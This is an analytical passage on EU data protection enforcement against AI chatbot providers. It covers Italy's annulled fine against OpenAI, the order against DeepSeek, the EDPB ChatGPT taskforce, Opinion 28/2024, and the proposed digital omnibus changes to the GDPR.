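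In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects a milder result. It writes that the case simply passes to the DPC, which will presumably take up the alleged violations. The EDPB's opinion supports this, since under it the lead authority continues the pending case rather than starting a new one about later conduct. But an opinion cannot create a power the GDPR does not give. If the DPC fined OpenAI for failing to report the breach in March 2023, OpenAI could argue in an Irish court that Ireland had no competence at that time, and the argument would not be frivolous.

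The distinction between completed and continuing violations is also harder to apply than Christakis and Monga suggest. Missing a deadline is a completed violation once the deadline passes. Training a model without a proper legal basis might stop being a violation when the training ends, or the violation might continue for as long as the company offers the model. A rule that gave the breach to the Italian authority and the training to the Irish one would fit the facts, but OpenAI would have to defend the same product before two authorities, which the one-stop-shop is meant to prevent.

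The Garante does not seem to have appealed. The day after the ruling, it said it could not assess an appeal until it had the reasons, which became public on 28 May. According to PPC Land, an appeal to the Court of Cassation was still possible in June. In November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment. This is weak evidence that the Garante did not appeal, because an appeal can go unreported for months.

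Ghiglia told Reuters in 2023 that the board had decided to act swiftly. It imposed the block quickly, but the fine came nineteen months later. On Colla's reasoning, OpenAI's establishment in Ireland would have made no difference if the board had reached its decision before 15 February 2024.

### The order against DeepSeek

The board moved much faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, when the chatbot had suddenly become popular around the world, the Garante wrote to the two companies behind it, in Hangzhou and Beijing. According to Garante's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had 20 days to answer.

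According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could still log in. The full board, including Ghiglia, adopted limitation order no. 33 that day.

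The companies' position had some basis. Under Recital 23 of the GDPR, the mere fact that people in the EU can reach a website does not prove that a company intends to offer them a service. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, and the app was no longer in the Italian stores. But the companies had previously distributed the app there and were still serving the Italians who had signed up, so the board was probably right that the GDPR applied. It spent only a few lines on the question and called the answer beyond doubt.

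The board found that the companies had failed to cooperate (Article 31) and had no representative in the EU (Article 27). The privacy policy was incomplete and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, which made it hard for people to exercise their rights. The board also treated storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure, without explaining what was insecure about it. The text shows signs of haste. It dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself, presumably a slip for 2024, and it imposes a "definitive" limitation when the investigation was just beginning.

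Ghiglia emphasized the companies' attitude. Dataconomy reports that he said DeepSeek's lack of cooperation had hampered discussions, which agrees with the remark in Madhyamam that the reply had made matters worse. Both accounts are second-hand. Reuters' *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection* also attributes the block to a lack of information about the use of personal data. Ghiglia's emphasis makes sense in practice, because an authority that gets no answers cannot tell whether a milder measure would be enough. Legally, though, poor cooperation is a minor breach, and without the board's other findings it would be a weak reason for shutting down a service.

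The procedure was better than in March 2023. The Garante asked questions before it acted, and the whole board made the decision instead of the president alone. The companies at least had a chance to respond, though they mainly used it to deny that there was a case to answer.

### Why the order was hard to enforce

OpenAI had itself cut off access from Italy within a day, but DeepSeek's makers only partly complied. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, some time after the order, that the app was still missing from the stores, but people who had already downloaded it could use it and anyone could reach the website.

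The Garante wrote to Aiip, an association of Italian internet providers that does not include the biggest ones, such as TIM, WindTre and Fastweb. The Garante described the violation but did not ask for the site to be blocked, because no Italian law let it require this. Aiip said it was open to dialogue and blocked nothing. Italian law does require providers to block illegal betting sites and pirated football streams. The Garante told Longo that without a similar power over unlawful services "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

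To get round the problem, the Garante was considering help from Agcom, the communications authority, or a new law from Parliament. Agcom has more tools but no explicit mandate for privacy under the EU's Digital Services Act. Longo thought the Garante's powers would remain weak without a new law, and this seems right. The order threatens criminal penalties and fines for disobedience, but these deter a company much less when it has no staff, office or bank account in the country, and no representative in the EU to receive the letters.

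The order covers the service that the two companies run, so even a perfect block would not have applied to the models that DeepSeek publishes for others to download. An Italian firm that runs one of these models on its own computers sends no data to China.

The order appears to be still in force. Christakis described it in March 2026 as a continuing ban, and Garante Privacy's July 2026 summary of the authority's work in 2025 lists the order without indicating that it has ended. The summary also gives no result for the investigation. Christakis wrote that the ban had effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market, but that is too strong if the website remained as accessible as Longo found it.

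### Moving to Dublin or staying away

OpenAI obeyed the Garante's urgent order because it wanted to do business in Europe. It opened an Irish subsidiary for the same reason, and the Garante lost its fine because of that subsidiary. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so the Garante keeps its jurisdiction but has few ways to make the companies comply. The authority had a similar problem later in 2025, when it ordered a provisional limitation on data processing by a British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app for making fake nude pictures of real people.

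Christakis and Monga ask what would happen if DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel, followed OpenAI's example. If DeepSeek set up an EU subsidiary and won recognition for it a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine and every other one still pending would fail under Colla's reasoning. PPC Land calls this a playbook for any non-EU provider.

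The danger is real but probably smaller than that. The establishment has to be genuine, and it would give the lead authority a company within reach that it could fine for whatever DeepSeek went on doing. A company that can ignore an Italian order with few consequences would lose much of that freedom. The move makes more sense for a company that intends to settle in Europe anyway, and nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI chose its dates to escape the fine. It is also unclear whether order no. 33 would survive such a move. The board called the limitation definitive, which might make it a final decision in the EDPB's sense, but the board also reserved further measures until the end of an investigation that would presumably go to the new lead authority.

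Companion chatbots, which play a friend or an invented character, have led to a third result, an ordinary fine on an American company. The Garante blocked one of them, Replika, in February 2023 over risks to children, and in 2025 it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. That was about a hundredth of OpenAI's fine. The failings resembled OpenAI's, with gaps in the privacy notice, a late impact assessment, and weak protection and age checks for minors. The company also appointed an EU representative late. Only companies without an EU establishment need one, so the Garante presumably had no lead authority to defer to.

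## The ChatGPT taskforce and the European debate

### Why the authorities set up a taskforce

In April 2023 OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so every other national authority could have followed Italy with its own demands. On 13 April, two days after adopting its nine measures, the Garante reported on the case at a remote meeting of the EDPB. According to the minutes of the *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the members decided to launch a taskforce on possible enforcement against OpenAI, open to any interested authority.

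At the same meeting, the EDPB adopted a binding decision on Meta's data transfers to the United States, with 27 EU members in favour and one abstaining. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, the EDPB settles disputes over a lead authority's draft decision, and the lead authority must follow the result. OpenAI had no lead authority, so there was no draft to vote on. The taskforce never had the power to make binding decisions. Its purpose, as the EDPB (2023) announced that day, was to foster cooperation and exchange information.

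In January 2024 the EDPB made the taskforce's mandate more specific. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks: sharing information about OpenAI and the open cases, coordinating the authorities' public statements, and quickly identifying issues that needed a common approach. The taskforce could not fine OpenAI, give it orders or stop a member from acting alone.

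### The report of May 2024

The taskforce published its report on 23 May 2024 and called its conclusions "preliminary views" because the national investigations were still open. Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, described them as a "common denominator" among the authorities, which means that any one authority might take a stricter line.

The report divides OpenAI's use of personal data into five stages, as the compliance firm Global Relay explains in *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*:

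1. collecting the training data
2. preparing those data
3. training the model
4. handling users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers
5. training on users' prompts

The division is useful because the stages affect different people. The first three can involve anyone whose name appears on the web, while the last mainly involves users, who at least know they are dealing with OpenAI. Order no. 114 had addressed the legal basis only for the last stage.

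OpenAI relied on legitimate interest to justify using data copied from the web, and the taskforce did not reject this. OpenAI would have to identify its interest, show that it needed the data for it, and weigh it against people's rights and reasonable expectations. Safeguards could help shift that balance in its favour. *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024), by the London barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, quotes the suggested safeguards: precise criteria for collection, excluding certain kinds of data or sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The taskforce accepted that nobody could examine such large amounts of data case by case, as the Irish law firm William Fry notes in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, but OpenAI had to prove that its safeguards worked.

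When it suggested deletion, the taskforce presumably wanted filters to remove most details about private people, not all personal data. A model trained on text without any personal data could not name Italy's prime minister. The request is reasonable, but the taskforce did not say how much removal would be enough.

The report is clearer on fairness. It says a company may not shift its risks to users, for example through terms that make them responsible for whatever they type. Suppose a manager pastes an employee's medical history into ChatGPT, and a later version of the model reproduces it for a stranger. OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing out that its terms prohibited the manager from entering that information. The taskforce reasons that a company offering a chatbot to the public should assume that people will enter personal data sooner or later.

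The report is strictest on accuracy. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users that ChatGPT's answers may be biased or made up, since people are likely to take them as fact. But it concluded that such measures are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This seems right in the case of an accountant whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster, because a general warning does not remove the accusation.

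It is harder to say what *would* be sufficient. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, taking into account the purpose for which they are used. It does not require a model to make no errors about people, a standard no language model could meet. OpenAI had already told the Garante that it could not correct individual errors. A filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating the accusation after the accountant complains might still count as a reasonable step, but she would first have to find out about the accusation.

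### What happened to the investigations

The other national inquiries had produced no decision by March 2026. Theodore Christakis recalls in the Cross-Border Data Forum article that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another country's authority said its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. The pending complaints included at least five in France and one in Poland, where the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik objected to invented details about his life. The Austrian privacy group noyb added a complaint about accuracy in April 2024.

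OpenAI's move to Ireland probably explains much of this. According to a footnote in the taskforce's report, pending cases about continuing violations should go to the new lead authority, and Christakis suspects that this absorbed or froze several of them. He also thinks the investigations and the taskforce added to the pressure that led OpenAI to establish itself in Europe.

The EDPB later widened the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement in general. According to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*, no new binding guidance has replaced the taskforce's first conclusions.

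### Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued on 17 December, is the fullest common position, though it came from a different procedure. The DPC had asked for a formal opinion on AI models that September, noting that the national authorities had no harmonised position. Authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate a company, but it does not decide any company's case.

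The DPC first asked whether a trained model is itself personal data. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A model consists of numbers, called parameters, that record statistical relationships in the training text. The EDPB answered that these parameters can still "absorb" personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Both assessments take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

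The answer therefore depends partly on who has access to the model. A model that only a company's employees can use may pass with less testing than one that anybody can download and attack. The developer has to document its tests, for example against membership inference, a technique for working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Passing such a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the authority finds the documentation unconvincing, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Few developers of large chatbots could be confident of passing, since their models routinely answer questions about real people.

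The opinion confirms that training can rely on legitimate interest and explains the three steps in more detail. A company might want to train a chatbot on newspapers and on a forum for people with debts. Its interest is acceptable, since the EDPB gives a conversational agent as an example. The company must then ask whether it needs all the personal data, or could replace names and email addresses with invented ones. Finally, it must weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. Someone who gives a newspaper interview may expect wide reuse of it, but someone who describes their debts on a forum probably does not, and financial data can do serious harm if a model repeats them, so the company would do well to leave the forum out.

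The EDPB also lists measures that can improve a company's position in the balance, if they go beyond what the law already requires:

- waiting for a time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object
- letting people opt out without giving a reason
- respecting websites that refuse automated copying
- informing people through media campaigns

The last of these is what the Garante had imposed on OpenAI as an obligation in 2023.

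Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, lawyers at Bird & Bird, write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical solutions. The complaint is fair, because the opinion lists many factors without weighting them. It also leaves nearly every result to a case-by-case assessment, so two authorities could follow it carefully and disagree about the same model.

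It also leaves out Article 9 of the GDPR, which may be the biggest obstacle. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as those on health, religion or political opinions, unless a special exception applies. The EDPB recalls a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if a company collects it in bulk, cannot separate the items at that point, and the set contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies. A copy of much of the web certainly contains sensitive items. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" helps only a little, because the taskforce had already pointed out that being accessible online does not satisfy it. A company could therefore establish a legitimate interest and still breach Article 9.

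The DPC's last question was what happens to a model that was trained unlawfully. An authority can fine the developer, order it to erase the unlawfully processed data or, if nothing milder works and the measure is proportionate, order it to erase the entire model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations for later use of the model.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | The unlawful training counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest to run the model |
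| Another company runs such a model | That company should have checked how the developer trained it, especially if an authority or court has found a breach |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, but an authority can still act against the training |

The second situation applies to an Italian firm that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model, a use outside the scope of order no. 33. The firm may have to show that it looked into the model's origins. It is unclear how it could do so, since developers seldom publish their training data. Italian law may be stricter still. The EDPB notes that Article 2-decies of Italy's data protection code forbids the use of unlawfully processed data.

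### Ireland's method and Italy's

The DPC asked for the opinion during the pause it had negotiated with Meta in June 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by the time Meta resumed training in May 2025, its technical safeguards included removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output. In its court action over Grok, which ended with X's undertaking in September 2024, the DPC became the first lead authority to use such urgent powers against an AI company.

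Ireland's method has clear advantages. The DPC used Meta's pause to obtain guidance for all of Europe. X could put its case to a judge, whereas OpenAI first learned of the Garante's demands from an order that took effect immediately.

But the Irish method depends on a company wanting to stay on good terms with the regulator, or at least having a subsidiary that an Irish court can reach. It would have achieved little with DeepSeek. Negotiation also produces no ruling. Christakis, who praises the results, adds that the rest of the market can learn what the rules are only from formal enforcement. Meta's competitors can see what Meta changed, but they cannot tell which changes the law required and which ones Meta offered voluntarily.

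Italy's orders were faster and more visible, and anyone could read and criticise the reasons for them. They suit an authority facing a foreign company that has already launched its product. The two methods therefore compete less than they first appear to, and after OpenAI's move the Garante can use such orders mainly against companies not established in the EU.

### Who should supervise AI

A good argument supports Stanzione's claim that the Garante should enforce the AI Act in Italy. The Act exists partly to protect fundamental rights, which a privacy authority already does. The Garante is independent of the government, which matters when the police or a ministry is using the AI. It also had more experience with chatbots than any other Italian body. And since most AI systems that affect people use personal data, a company would have one supervisor for the AI Act and data protection law instead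 of two that might disagree.

The AI Act partly matches this view. For high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and justice, Article 74(8) requires each country to choose as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence.

In Article 20 of Law 132/2025, Italy's Parliament instead made the digital agency AgID responsible for accrediting the bodies that assess AI systems, and gave inspections and penalties to the cybersecurity agency ACN. The best argument for this choice is that the AI Act is largely a product safety law. Checking whether a medical device or a machine's control system is reliable takes engineers, and the Garante employs mostly lawyers. An authority whose main concern is personal data might also neglect faults that don't involve such data, such as an error in a bridge calculation.

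The weakness of Italy's choice is that both agencies answer to the government, which limits their independence. AgID must also promote AI, which is in tension with supervising it. Letting the two agencies supervise police use of high-risk AI would be hard to reconcile with Article 74(8).

The dispute matters less for chatbots such as ChatGPT, though, because the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so neither the Garante nor ACN would supervise OpenAI's models as such. Law 132/2025 also leaves the Garante's GDPR powers unchanged. Stanzione mainly lost the supervision of systems that, for instance, select job applicants or assess people for benefits.

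### The proposal to ease the GDPR for AI

While Italy was deciding who would enforce the new AI law, the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR. Its "digital omnibus" of 19 November 2025, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, contained several changes that matter for AI. The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes two of them in *The Digital Omnibus*. Information would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in training.

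The best argument for these changes is that they would provide legal certainty. Under Opinion 28/2024, legitimate interest can already support training, but a company learns whether its own training was lawful only after an authority examines it, perhaps years later. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones. The exception to Article 9 addresses a real problem, since a strict reading of the Court of Justice's ruling would make nearly all training on web data unlawful, whatever safeguards a developer adopts.

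*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, supports both changes. It also defends Article 41a, a further proposal on data with the names removed or replaced, because it would have given a body other than the EDPB, the Commission, authority to interpret what counts as personal data. This argument has some merit, since a broad definition expands the data protection authorities' own powers. But the Commission isn't a neutral interpreter either, because it wants to promote Europe's AI industry.

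The EDPB's reaction was mixed. In a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, it asked in February 2026 for Article 41a to be deleted. The two bodies supported the proposal on AI training, provided that the law added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). National governments were at first more hostile than the privacy authorities. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text opposed Article 88c altogether.

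The article returned within six months. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that includes it as Article 88bis. The article allows the use of personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

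noyb attacked the text two days later in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026). It argues that companies would no longer have to show that their interest outweighs people's rights, because the law would assume it. The permission would cover people who have never used an AI product, and things they wrote in chats or on social media decades ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, expects the main beneficiaries to be companies such as Google and Meta, which hold the largest stores of such data. noyb also objects that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, already apply to everyone.

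Whether noyb is right depends on how courts would read the article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, with a right to object. If the full legitimate interest test survives, Article 88bis adds little to what the EDPB said in 2024. But judges tend to assume that a new article changes something, and AI companies would certainly argue that this one favours them. noyb's worry is serious, but its phrase "virtually no restrictions" goes too far, because the duties to inform people, keep data secure and answer requests for erasure would continue. Most of what the Garante held against OpenAI in 2024 would still be a violation.

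According to noyb, Germany supported the change, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both could be true, since the German objections Rudl describes concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

None of the changes to the GDPR is law yet. The part of the omnibus that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data still needs the European Parliament's approval. The positions of Parliament's political groups were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only after that.
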